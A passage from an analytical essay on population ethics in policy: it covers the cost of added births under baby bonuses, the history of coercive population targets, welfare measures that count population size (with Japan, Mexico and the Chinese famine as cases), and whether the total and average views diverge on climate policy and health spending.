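All three estimates may be too low if the bonus led some parents to have a child sooner but not to have more children. For these parents, it changed only the timing of a birth, as car seats did for the families that delayed a third child, so the bonus would add fewer people in the long run.

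The difference between Quebec and the other two programs partly reflects who received the money. Few families have a third child, so large payments for third births waste less on births that would have happened anyway. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Australia by calculating how sensitive the overall fertility rate was to births in each group of women. Relative to the number of babies born in each group, third and later births offered the most scope for raising the rate.

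New programs still pay for every child. In 2025 China introduced a national subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, or 10,800 yuan in total. If it raised births by 2%, each added birth would cost about 550,000 yuan. The United States is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. If that raised births by 1%, each added birth would cost about $101,000. Neither program has run long enough to show whether families end up larger.

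### A price is not a value

A government can use the cost per added birth to see which of two policies adds births more cheaply, but not to decide whether another birth is worth the money. Drago's A$126,000 might be good or poor value. It is more than the A$71,400 per IVF birth implied by the survey of Australian taxpayers, but far less than the value a health service would put on saving a newborn.

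The cost per added birth also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the child. If twice as many families respond to a bonus, that cost falls by nearly half, although each added child's life is as good as before. Chen and colleagues thought it "not feasible" to put a dollar value on small increases in fertility, so they ranked groups of women on an arbitrary scale instead.

The price also doesn't measure what society gives up. As Enke noted about his own proposed bonuses, a cash payment moves money from taxpayers to parents without using up labor or materials. With an A$3,000 bonus and a 3% rise in births, A$100,000 of the A$103,000 spent per additional birth goes to families whose decisions did not change. A planner should count that money as a benefit to them.

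A government that knows the price of an extra birth and keeps paying it may also want to help parents or win votes, so its spending doesn't show that it values the birth itself at that price or more.

### Targets and coercion

Officials who have to reach a target for births may find it cheaper to pressure people than to persuade them. Enke intended his program to be voluntary, but he suggested paying $148 to $260 for a vasectomy in countries where the average income was $100 a year. A man who can't feed his family may not feel free to refuse about two years' income. Enke also suggested paying women $10 at each clinic visit, about three times a year, if an examination showed that they were not pregnant.

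India set targets for sterilizations and IUD insertions. Livingstone reports that in 1969–70 states achieved between 17% and 80% of their sterilization targets. During the state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, the national government pushed for far more sterilizations. Officials withheld wages, licenses and housing from people who refused, and police rounded up men for vasectomies. Doctors performed about eight million sterilizations in 1976–77. The historian Matthew Connelly's account of the wider movement, as summarized in C-Fam's *New Book Cites US and UN-Manufactured Scares over Population Growth*, describes IUD insertions without follow-up care and public humiliation of poor families with three or more children. China enforced its one-child policy with heavy fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilizations.

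In a calculation like Enke's, coercion counts only as a saving, because an operation performed under threat prevents as many births as a voluntary one and the government doesn't have to pay a bonus.

Targets for more births have led to coercion too. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions and restricted contraception. Births nearly doubled the next year, then fell again as women turned to illegal abortions. By the 1980s the country had the highest rate of maternal deaths in Europe.

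## Measuring national progress when population counts

Income per head, which Enke wanted poor countries to raise, is also the usual measure of national progress. By that measure, a country that doubles both its income and its population has made no progress. *Population and Welfare* (Klenow, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two countries whose productivity rises at the same rate. One keeps its population constant, so consumption per person rises, while the other keeps consumption per person constant and supports more people. Only the first counts as a success in growth statistics, although both countries had the same options.

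In *Population and Welfare*, the same four economists (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) propose a measure that counts people as well as living standards. They ask how different the history of economic growth would look if the total view were correct, but they do not claim that it is. The country figures below come from the January 2025 version. The article came out in 2026, according to EconPapers' *American Economic Journal* listing, and the abstract of the accepted version, on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, has the same headline results.

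### How much consumption is a person worth?

Suppose a country has *N* identical people who each consume *c* a year. Each gets a yearly wellbeing, or *utility*, of *u*(*c*), with zero as the value of being dead. The country's welfare that year is

*W* = *N* × *u*(*c*)

If the population grows by 1%, welfare grows by 1%. If consumption per person grows by 1%, welfare grows by less, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose it raises each person's utility by only 0.2%. Consumption would then have to grow by 5% to do as much good as 1% more people. This exchange rate is called *v*, and in general

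*v* = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The growth formula follows in three steps:

1. Welfare growth equals population growth plus growth in utility per person.
2. Growth in utility per person equals growth in consumption per person divided by *v*.
3. Multiplying everything by *v* converts welfare growth into units of consumption.

The result is

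welfare growth = *v* × population growth + growth in consumption per person

Setting *v* to 0 gives the usual measure per head, and setting it to 1 gives growth in the country's total consumption.

To estimate *v*, Adhami and colleagues use the value of a statistical life. Economists often infer this value from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death in return for $740 a year, their employers pay $7.4 million for one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses $7.4 million, in 2006 prices. A middle-aged American had about 40 years left to live, so each year was worth about $185,000. Dividing this by average consumption, which was $38,000 including government services, gives a *v* of 4.87.

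Few poor countries have good estimates of this kind, so Adhami and colleagues extrapolate from the American one. They assume that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, which makes *v* equal to 4.87 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to the American level in 2006. At a tenth of that level, *v* is about 2.6. In 2019, *v* ranged from just under 2 in Ethiopia to about 5 in the United States.

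### Japan and Mexico

Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico. Over the same period Mexico's population tripled, while Japan's grew by about 30%. The table gives yearly averages.

| | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption per person | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Population growth | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Average *v* | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Contribution of population | 1.7 points | 6.8 points |
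| Welfare growth | 4.9% | 8.6% |

(The contributions differ slightly from *v* times population growth because Adhami and colleagues multiply the two each year and then average.)

Mexico's lead doesn't depend on a high value of *v*. With a constant *v*, the two countries tie when a point of population growth is worth about 0.9 points of consumption growth. Even if *v* is 1, Mexico is slightly ahead, at 3.8% against 3.7%.

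In the 2010s, Japan's consumption per person grew by 0.4% a year while its population shrank by about 0.15% a year. The population loss outweighed the gain in consumption, so Japan's welfare fell by 0.3% a year even though the average person became slightly better off.

### Results for 101 countries

Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1% a year and welfare by 6.2%. At those rates, living standards double about every 33 years and welfare about every 12. Population growth averaged 1.8% a year, and *v* averaged 2.7. Population growth accounts for two-thirds of welfare growth when all countries are weighted equally, but about half when they are weighted by population, which gives China much more influence.

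Many countries also change rank. Mexico rises from about the 35th percentile to the 88th, and Kenya from the 23rd to the 61st. China falls from about the 90th to about the 45th, and Germany, whose population grew by only 0.2% a year, falls to the 11th.

In sub-Saharan Africa, consumption per person fell by 1.4% a year in the 1990s, after smaller falls in the two previous decades. Total welfare still rose by 2.3% a year in the 1990s because the population was growing quickly. Defenders of the total view can say that millions of additional people had lives worth living. But people who lived through those decades, and whose consumption fell with the average, were no better off.

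### Which results are robust?

Adhami and colleagues recalculated the growth rates under other assumptions about utility and the value of life. In the table, "more curvature" means utility levels off faster as consumption rises, and "less curvature" means it levels off more slowly.

| Average welfare growth per year | United States | Japan | Mexico | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person only | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
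| Main estimate | 6.5% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Less curvature | 7.3% | 6.3% | 14.5% | 30.4% |
| More curvature | 5.5% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| *v* of 4.87 everywhere | 7.0% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| *v* of 1 everywhere | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Value of a statistical life halved | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 3.5% |

Mexico beats Japan in every row except the first. Ethiopia's position is much less certain because it depends on how *v* varies between rich and poor countries, and the evidence on that is mixed. A review of more than 40 studies found that the value of a statistical life rises less than proportionally with income, which suggests that *v* is higher in poor countries. Studies that follow one country over time suggest the opposite, as do very low estimates from Kenya.

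In the main estimate, *v* averages 0.7 for Ethiopia and 4.4 for the United States. With logarithmic utility, *v* is also the utility of one person for one year. Adding an American to the population, or keeping one alive for another year, therefore contributes about six times as much welfare as doing the same for an Ethiopian. The burden study avoids this disparity by using a single life table.

The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. Dividing Adhami and colleagues' welfare growth rates by *v* converts them from consumption units to population units. With period averages, this gives roughly 6% a year for Ethiopia, 2.6% for Mexico and 1.3% for Japan. Ethiopia moves from last to first among these three countries, although the welfare function is unchanged. Across all the countries, the correlation between growth rates in the two units is only 0.50. Population units are arguably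 more natural for a planner who accepts the total view, because they show the percentage change in *W*. Consumption units are easier to compare with ordinary growth statistics.

Other adjustments matter less. Accounting for inequality within countries lowers average welfare growth between 1980 and 2007 from 6.1% to 6.0%, although South Africa's growth falls by 0.8 percentage points. Crediting migrants to the country where they were born gives results that correlate at 0.92 with the original results.

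The basic formula also leaves out the value parents place on their children. In a richer model for six countries, parents care about leisure, how many children they have, and their children's consumption and skills. Estimated welfare growth is lower in all six. The biggest difference is in Mexico, where the estimate for 2006 to 2019 drops from 6.5% to 3.4% a year, partly because parents had less leisure and fewer children. Population also counts for less in this model because a child's consumption benefits both the child and the parents, which makes consumption more valuable relative to adding people.

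### Longer lives and additional lives

A population can grow because more people are born, people live longer, or people move in. The formula treats all three alike. But almost everyone thinks it is good for people to live longer, while someone neutral about births sees no gain in the births themselves.

Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, estimate how much population growth came from longer lives rather than from births and migration. For 24 mostly rich countries, they simulated growth with actual births and migration but with death rates at each age held at their starting level, which was the 1960 level for most of the countries. Average population growth falls from 0.72% to 0.53% a year in the simulation, so longer lives account for about a quarter of actual growth.

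The share of population growth that comes from longer lives varies widely between countries. Without the effect of longer lives, population growth falls from 0.51% to 0.15% in Japan, but only from 1.03% to 0.89% in the United States. A planner could use these figures to count longer lives and ignore the rest of population growth. Multiplying population growth's contribution to welfare growth by each country's share gives welfare growth of about 4.4% a year for Japan and 2.8% for the United States, instead of 4.9% and 6.5%, which puts Japan ahead.

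This calculation probably understates the contribution of longer lives. If a girl survives because death rates have fallen and later has two children, the simulation still counts the children's births even though it removes many survivors like her. The 24 countries also exclude most of the places where child mortality fell the most. Some of the remaining growth comes from immigration rather than births, including much of America's. Those immigrants would have existed anyway, and their main gain is a better life, which a planner can value without taking any view on births.

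### From small risks to the value of being born

Adhami and colleagues assume that an American who needs almost 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life would need the same increase to accept a 1% chance of never having been born. They acknowledge that an extra year may be worth more than the average year of life, because people build up experiences and relationships, or less, because health declines with age.

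The two trades also differ because a worker who demands extra pay for a dangerous job has plans to finish and perhaps children to support, while someone who is never conceived has neither. The worker's extra pay shows how much she wants to keep her life, and it may be a good guide to how good that life is for her. But it doesn't show that the world would have been worse if she had never existed, which defenders of neutrality deny. The estimate of *v* therefore assumes the total view and can't be evidence for it.

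Even on the total view, wages are a weak guide to where zero utility lies. With logarithmic utility and a *v* of 4.87 at $38,000, utility reaches zero at about $290 of consumption a year. If the value of a statistical life is half as large, the zero point rises to about $3,400. If utility levels off faster, as economists often assume, the zero point is about $6,500. We cannot tell which of these is right from evidence about American workers who consume tens of thousands of dollars a year.

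These differences greatly affect the results for poor countries. With logarithmic utility and the lower value of life, *v* is negative in 67 of the 101 countries in 1960. With utility that levels off faster, it is negative in 84. Population growth in those countries would count as a loss and deaths as a gain. Adhami and colleagues avoid this by changing the shape of the utility function so that *v* is zero in the poorest country and year in their data, Zimbabwe in 1995. This is reasonable, since people in poor countries plainly want to go on living, but the data then can't show that life there was worth living, because the method assumes it.

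*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows how sensitive such inferences can be to the assumed interest rate, even within one country. It uses growth in the value of a statistical life to estimate that Americans' lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while standard utility functions imply roughly a doubling. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

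### Yearly totals and whole lives

Adhami and colleagues add up utility for one year at a time because GDP works the same way, and because adding up whole lives would require speculative forecasts. On the total view, this loses little as long as someone eventually adds up all the years. Applying other views requires knowing which years belong to the same life.

Under the critical-level view, for example, if a planner subtracts a critical level from each person's utility every year, a poor person whose yearly utility is below that level lowers the total for as long as she lives, so her death counts as an improvement. If the planner instead evaluates whole lives, it subtracts the critical level once for each person who ever exists. The subtraction is then the same whether or not the planner saves her, so an extra year that is good for her counts as a gain.

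Welfare in a single year also doesn't measure what a country leaves for the future. A government that sells its forests and spends the money can raise this year's consumption but leave later generations worse off. Wealth accounts are meant to detect this. *Inclusive wealth* is the money value of a country's physical capital, its people's skills and its natural resources. The United Nations' *Inclusive Wealth Report 2012* divided inclusive wealth by current population for each of 20 countries.

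Yamaguchi (2017), in *Wealth and population growth under dynamic average utilitarianism*, divides it instead by everyone who will share it, now and in the future, with future people discounted. This applies a version of the average view proposed by Dasgupta. Wealth per person then rises only if wealth grows faster than the discounted population, which grows at a rate of

discount rate − (current population / discounted present and future population)

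The second row for each country in the table shows how fast its wealth would have to grow to pass this test.

| | Discount rate 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: actual wealth growth | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nigeria: required growth | 0.05% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Russia: actual wealth growth | −0.5% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Russia: required growth | −0.3% | −0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

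Nigeria passes only at the lowest discount rate, and Russia fails at every rate. The test becomes easier for Nigeria as the planner gives more weight to the distant future, because with almost no discounting the denominator covers nearly four centuries of people, and a few decades of rapid population growth hardly change it.

At Yamaguchi's main rate of 5%, four of the 20 countries (Colombia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Venezuela) get a different verdict for 1990 to 2008 than with wealth per current person. South Africa's required growth rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8% a year. Its wealth grew by 2.4% at the start of the period, only 0.2% in 1999 and 2.3% at the end, so it passed in most years.

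Yamaguchi also tried counting population itself as a form of wealth, using the value of a statistical life. On both the total view and Dasgupta's average, the yearly change in the value of the population was ten to a hundred times as large as the change in other wealth per person. Yamaguchi's value for a year of life is much higher than the one Adhami and colleagues use, about $410,000 for an American instead of $185,000, mainly because Yamaguchi discounts future years, which reduces the remaining years of life to 16. With consumption of $38,000, that would give a *v* of about 11.

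A planner could avoid such large numbers by adding up each year's average utility, which leaves the number of people out of the total. Yamaguchi suggests starting with this version to avoid controversy, since it doesn't require a zero point for utility. But it avoids the controversy only by giving an additional life no value of its own.

Accounts that cover several generations also need a unit for comparing people whose lives never overlap. A dollar in 2026 is no use to a worker who died in 1970. Barcons, Dávila and Schaab (2026), in *Intergenerational Welfare Assessments*, prove that only units based on *perpetual consumption*, meaning consumption at every date, always allow such comparisons. The worker and a child born in 2000 both value such a unit because some of the consumption falls within each of their lifetimes.

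Using these units, Barcons and colleagues find that some changes to a Pareto-efficient economy help the winners more than they hurt the losers. They use this result to justify public pensions, which transfer resources between generations, in a new way. The units make gains to a worker and a child comparable, but a planner would still have to decide whether the child's birth was itself a gain.

### What the growth figures leave out

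Adhami and colleagues stress that their figures are not policy advice. Mexico's 8.6% doesn't show that its families were the right size, because the calculation doesn't estimate how a different number of births would have changed consumption. More people may produce more ideas, for example, but also more pollution. Adhami and colleagues also apply the total view only to people who actually lived between 1960 and 2019, so they don't have to defend the repugnant conclusion.

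Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that continued low fertility would probably reduce American living standards slightly, and only after a long delay, while raising fertility to the level that keeps the population stable would lower them for several decades. To choose a policy with the growth formula, a planner would need estimates like these for the consumption term, as well as a value for *v*.

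### The famine in China

The Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961 is a hard test for all these measures because it involved both deaths and missing births, which Deaton puts at 35 million and perhaps 40 million. China had roughly 660 million people at the end of 1961, so without the famine it might have had about 735 million.

The formula needs a *v* for China at that time. In the 1960s, population growth of 2.3% a year contributed 2.2 points to China's welfare growth, which implies a *v* of about 1. The table shows the change in everybody's consumption that would have been as good or bad as the loss of people in 1961. It holds consumption per person constant, so it leaves out the survivors' hunger.

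| Measure | 35 million deaths | 40 million missing births | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (*v* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main estimate (*v* about 1) | −5% | −5% | −10% |
| *v* of 2.7 everywhere | −12% | −14% | −25% |
| *v* of 4.87 everywhere | −21% | −24% | −41% |
| Logarithmic utility, value of life halved (*v* about −1.5) | +7% | +9% | +17% |

The first row leaves out 35 million deaths, which is reason enough not to judge a famine by consumption per person. In practice, the missing births could even raise consumption per person, because fewer children leave more for everyone else at first, as in Enke's calculation. Wealth per person has the same flaw. Deaths destroy some of the country's wealth, because people's skills are lost when they die, but a missing birth only reduces the number of people who share what is left.

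The last row is absurd because it counts mass starvation as a benefit. Adhami and colleagues rule it out by adjusting the utility function, but measuring utility over whole lives would give a better reason to reject it. Suppose a woman's utility would be −2 in the worst year of the famine and 1 in each of the next forty years. If she dies at the start of the worst year, that year's total rises by 2, but her lifetime utility falls by 38.

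The middle rows have a different problem because they count a death and a missing birth as the same loss. The deaths and births columns differ only because there were more missing births. A planner can separate the two by multiplying the missing births by *w*, the weight on new lives. In the main estimate, the total loss is then about 5% if *w* is zero, 8% if it is a half and 10% if it is 1. The deaths alone make the famine a catastrophe, so a planner doesn't have to settle the value of a birth to know that preventing the famine would have been right.

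The weight given to births matters more when the loss is counted over whole lives instead of a single year. If the people who starved would have lived another 30 years on average, and the missing children would have lived 50, the deaths account for about 1 billion lost years of life and the missing births for about 2 billion. If missing births count fully, they make up two-thirds of the loss, compared with just over half in 1961 alone.

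But some of those births were only postponed. Chinese birth rates rose sharply in 1962 and 1963 as couples had children they had put off or replaced children who had died. If half of the 40 million missing births took place later, the permanent loss would be 20 million lives, or about 1 billion years of life, roughly as many as were lost through the deaths. On the total view, the children born later make up for the missing ones, but no later birth could compensate the people who starved.

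## When the choice of formula changes the policy

A planner could condemn the Chinese famine without deciding how much a birth is worth. Kuruc and colleagues think most real policies can be judged this way, because rival formulas usually lead to the same choice in practice, even though they conflict in philosophers' examples.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, warned that the choice between total and average wellbeing "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach." Broome had the same worry, because climate change may alter how many people live. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, reply that if every plausible formula favors the same climate policy, a planner can adopt that policy without choosing a formula.

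### Slowing a population decline

Kuruc and colleagues illustrate their claim with an imaginary economy in which everyone's life is worth living. Wellbeing per person grows at a constant rate *g*, and the population shrinks at a constant rate *n*. They ask whether it would be better if the population shrank more slowly.

Suppose wellbeing per person and population both start at 1. If *n* is larger than *g*, adding up all future years gives

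- years of life: 1/*n*
- total wellbeing: 1/(*n* − *g*)
- average wellbeing: *n*/(*n* − *g*)

The table uses wellbeing growth of 1% a year.

| Population decline per year | Years of life | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 200 | 3 |

Slowing the decline raises the total because more people live, and it raises the average because a larger share of them live late, when life is better. If wellbeing fell by 1% a year instead, slowing the decline would still raise the total, from 33 to 40, but lower the average from 0.67 to 0.60.

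The result also depends on the assumption that a larger population does not make each person worse off. Suppose the slower decline lowered everyone's wellbeing by the same percentage in every year. On the average view, the slower decline would be worse if that loss were more than a third. On the total view, it would be worse only if the loss were more than half. The two views therefore favor different policies when the loss is between a third and a half.

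Kuruc and colleagues defend the assumption with modern growth theory. More people produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas people have to share land and minerals. Eden and Kuruc (2023) compare the two effects. Sharing resources among more people lowers the level of income, while extra ideas raise its growth rate, so the benefit of those ideas builds up over time.

The assumption is weaker for a single country, which can use ideas from anywhere. In the simulation for Nigeria described earlier, lower fertility raised income per head. A planner for Nigeria could therefore favor fewer births under the average view and more under the total view.

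The claim also leaves out the rule that counts only people who exist either way. In the imaginary economy, that rule ranks all rates of decline equally, because nobody who exists either way gains or loses. Kuruc and colleagues compare the total and average views, which they treat as roughly opposite ends of the range of formulas that ignore people's identities. They acknowledge that the recommendation these two views share conflicts with the common practice of leaving population size out of the calculation.

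### Two kinds of average

The average in the imaginary economy covers everyone from the starting year onwards. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also include past people, which strengthens the case for a larger future population. Suppose 100 billion past people had a wellbeing of 20 and 100 billion future people will have 80, so the average is 50. If there were instead 200 billion future people at 70, the average would be about 53. On the average view, the larger population is then better, even though everyone in the future is worse off.

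In the imaginary economy, a planner who adds up yearly averages, as Yamaguchi suggests, has no preference about how fast the population shrinks, because each year's average is the same at any rate of decline. Two planners who both say they maximize average wellbeing can therefore disagree about population policy.

### Carbon prices and the size of the population

*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compares the two views using yearly averages in DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, and warming destroys part of later output. A carbon price reduces emissions but costs money now.

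They ran the model with the United Nations' low, medium and high population projections, which are half a child per woman apart. For each projection, they found the path of carbon prices with the best score. The total view's score multiplies average wellbeing in each period by the number of people, while the average view's score uses average wellbeing alone. Both scores discount future wellbeing by 1.5% a year.

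| | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best 2025 carbon price, high instead of low population | 85% | 5% |
| Yearly savings in 2050, low instead of medium population | $157 billion | negligible |
| Value of the low population (medium = 100) | 40.4 | 100.6 |
| Value of the high population (medium = 100) | 192.3 | 99.5 |

On the total view, a larger future population means that warming will hurt more people, so the planner should spend more now on preventing it. Moving from the low population projection to the high one changes carbon prices about as much as cutting the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1%. A benefit a century away keeps 23% of its value at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. On the average view, population size affects the carbon price mainly through emissions, an effect that takes decades to matter.

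Surprisingly, the best peak temperature is lower with a larger population on both views, because a higher carbon price eliminates emissions sooner.

The savings in the table are on the cost of keeping warming below 2 °C, and Scovronick and colleagues show how they arise in the study's supplement. In 2050, cutting emissions costs 2.22% of income per head with the medium population and 2.14% with the low one. The difference is about $18 per person, or $157 billion for 8.7 billion people. In 2030 the savings are $61 billion, more than the estimated yearly shortfalls in funding for contraception ($5 billion) and for schooling in poorer countries ($40 billion), both of which tend to lower fertility.

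The early savings on the total view arise mainly because the planner has fewer future people to protect and can put off some of the cost. Having fewer emitters is not the main reason, because emissions pressure is the same on both views, yet the average view shows almost no savings before 2050.

In the last two rows, the low population is slightly better than the medium one on the average view but far worse on the total view, where the savings are tiny compared with the value of the missing lives. A planner therefore cannot use the total view in this model to justify lowering birth rates to fight climate change, even though that view is the standard objective in such models.

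The critical level determines how much worse the low population is. The model's wellbeing function reaches zero at an income of $3,775 per head, which works as a critical level. Lowering it to nearly zero raises the value of the low population from 40.4 to 77.7. Raising it to $43,915, roughly Britain's income per head at the time, makes the high and low populations equally good. Neither change affects the best carbon price, because each projection fixes the number of people in advance, so a critical level subtracts the same amount from the value of every climate policy. The model therefore excludes the possibility that worried Broome, that climate change could affect births or deaths.

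Kuruc and colleagues cite the study as evidence of agreement because both views imply much stronger emission cuts than the world would otherwise make. Budolfson and Spears add that political limits make agreement more likely. If the ideal cuts under both views are faster than any government can manage, the best option under both is the fastest feasible cuts. The views may still differ on how bad it would be to cut emissions by only 90%, and a planner with more precise options, such as any carbon price to the nearest dollar, would get different answers from them.

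### Later estimates

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) finds that population has less effect on warming than many people assume, because birth rates take decades to change the number of people. If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population by 0.2%, total emissions fall by 2% a year, and future emissions add up to 50 times this year's. With a constant population, they would add up to about 56 times this year's. Past emissions are also roughly 50 times this year's, so a constant population raises the all-time total by less than 6%.

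The full model, which extends DICE, compares the expected population decline with a future in which birth rates stop falling below the replacement level. By 2200, the second future has about 6 billion more people, and warming is 4.25 °C instead of 4.17 °C. If countries do much less to cut emissions, warming is 6.36 °C instead of 5.89 °C. These results are consistent with the savings from 2017, since $157 billion in 2050 is only about 0.08% of world income.

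The newer model also includes the benefits of more ideas and the cost of raising more children. The larger population has lower income per head in the coming decades, while the additional children are young. Later it has higher income per head, partly because productivity is about 3% higher in 2100 and over 10% higher in 2200. Budolfson and colleagues tested 192 versions of the model and found this long-run advantage in all of them. But every version assumes that a larger population or economy produces more ideas, so the tests show only that the advantage remains when that effect is weaker.

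Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, conclude that a smaller population can both raise income per head and cut emissions. Budolfson and colleagues accept that lower fertility might reduce yearly emissions in 2100 by 35%, as that study estimated, but point out that most of the carbon will already be in the atmosphere by then.

If the newer model is right, the smaller population's slight advantage under the average view may reverse. Whether it does depends on how much the planner discounts the future, because the losses come first and the gains later. Budolfson and colleagues deliberately do not add the losses and gains together.

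Budolfson, Spears or Kuruc co-wrote most of the studies behind the claim of agreement, so these are not independent confirmations of it.

### Limited resources

Kuruc and colleagues report that Lawson and Spears (2018) and Greaves (2019) found that the choice of formula makes little difference to the best population size when resources are finite. Readers might expect a limited supply of land, fuel or clean air to divide the two views, with the total view favoring more people and the average view favoring more resources for each person.

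Suppose a resource can support exactly 1,000 lives in total, regardless of when people live. Wellbeing is 50 in the first generation and rises by 5 with each later one.

| | Lives | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generations of 200 | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 |
| Ten generations of 100 | 1,000 | 72.5 | 72,500 |

Smaller generations are better on both views, because they let more people live at times when life is better. The choice affects when people live but not how many people ever live.

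The total and average formulas no longer agree if people can manage with less of the resource. If the same supply could support 2,000 people with a wellbeing of 40 each, total wellbeing would be 80,000, the highest of the three options, but average wellbeing would be the lowest.

### A small risk of extinction

Climate policy could also affect how many people ever live by changing the risk of human extinction. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) assumes that humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying out each year, plus an additional risk for every degree of warming above 1 °C. It compares continuing past emission trends with limiting warming to 3 °C or to 2 °C. The exponent β from the adjustable formula runs from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view.

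The table shows the best policy if the planner has a moderate aversion to inequality.

| Extra yearly risk of extinction per degree | Average view | β = 0.5 | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Every formula rejects continuing past trends, but the formulas disagree about the stricter limit when the added risk of extinction is tiny. A planner who values the number of future generations gives more weight to a small chance of losing them all. When the added risk is large enough, the average view also favors the stricter limit, because later generations are richer and losing them would lower the average.

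The views disagree over a wider range if the planner is more averse to inequality. With a stronger aversion, 3 °C is still the best choice under the average view at an added risk of 1 in 100,000. The published version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020), likewise reports that a preference for large populations generally favors the most ambitious policy.

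Nobody can measure a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, so a planner can't tell from data whether the actual risk is in the range where the formulas agree.

### When formulas agree

A planner can check whether the formulas agree by separating a policy's effect on people who exist either way from its effect on births. The table shows scores for two made-up policies, calculated the same way as for the car-seat laws, with *w* as the weight on new lives.

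| Policy | Lives saved | Births added | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment for older patients | 100 | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Pollution limit that also prevents miscarriages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Car-seat laws | 57 | −8,000 | 57 | −7,943 |

The cancer treatment is good at any plausible weight because it hardly affects births. The pollution limit is good at any weight from 0 to 1 because both of its effects are gains. The limit would be a loss only if new lives had a weight below −1, which would require a critical level far above the wellbeing of the people born.

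The formulas disagree about the car-seat laws because the laws' two effects are opposed and the effect on births is much larger. Such disagreement is especially likely when a policy works by adding or averting births. Contraception is the clearest case, with a break-even weight of about 17% on GiveWell's figures. Lowering birth rates to reduce emissions is another example.

Reducing the number of factory-farmed animals also works by preventing births. Kuruc and colleagues cite a finding that this raises both total and average wellbeing if the animals' lives are worse than no life. But if their lives are slightly worth living and below the average, having fewer animals raises the average and lowers the total. The planner then needs to know what level of wellbeing counts as zero, as well as which formula to use.

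Analysts can also agree that a policy is good but disagree about how much to spend on it. IVF improves health whether an analyst counts only mothers or whole families, but in the earlier example each QALY cost about twelve times as much when only mothers were counted. A planner with a limited budget has to compare such gains with others. Suppose that for the cost of the pollution limit, it could instead fund a malaria program that saves 150 lives and doesn't affect births. Both are good at every weight from 0 to 1, but the malaria program is better if *w* is below a half, and the pollution limit is better if *w* is above a half.

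## What an optimizer does with each way of counting

An optimizer scores every option it can find and picks the one with the highest score, so a questionable value for births can determine everything it does. The hypothetical health ministry below shows how. Nobody has run this planner, and its choices are inferred from the stated numbers.

### Three programs, four counts

Suppose the planner can afford one of three programs that cost the same:

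- Bed nets save 10 children, who gain 50 healthy years each.
- Contraception averts 200 births. Twelve of those children would have died early, and the 200 lives would have averaged 60 healthy years. Women and the children they already have gain 300 healthy years in total.
- Fertility treatment adds 10 births with the same prospects, and the parents gain 20 healthy years.

| What the planner counts | Bed nets | Contraception | Fertility treatment |
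|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by people who exist either way | 500 | 300 | 20 |
| Child deaths averted | 10 | 12 | −0.6 |
| Healthy years lived by anyone | 500 | −11,700 | 620 |
| Shortfall removed, from an ideal of 85 healthy years | 500 | 5,300 | −230 |

Contraception loses 12,000 healthy years in the third row because 200 people who would each have had 60 healthy years are never born. In the fourth row it gains 5,000 because each of those people would have fallen 25 years short of the ideal. Every program ranks first under at least one of the four ways of counting, and donors or health agencies use some version of each.

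Apart from child deaths, the counts differ here only in how long a new life must be to count as a gain. If that critical level is *c* healthy years, the scores are

- bed nets: 500
- contraception: 300 + 200 × (*c* − 60)
- fertility treatment: 20 + 10 × (60 − *c*)

Setting *c* to 0 gives the third row of the table, and setting it to 85 gives the fourth. Setting it to 60 makes a typical new life neutral, which gives the first row. Bed nets rank first when *c* is between 12 and 61, fertility treatment when it is lower, and contraception when it is higher.

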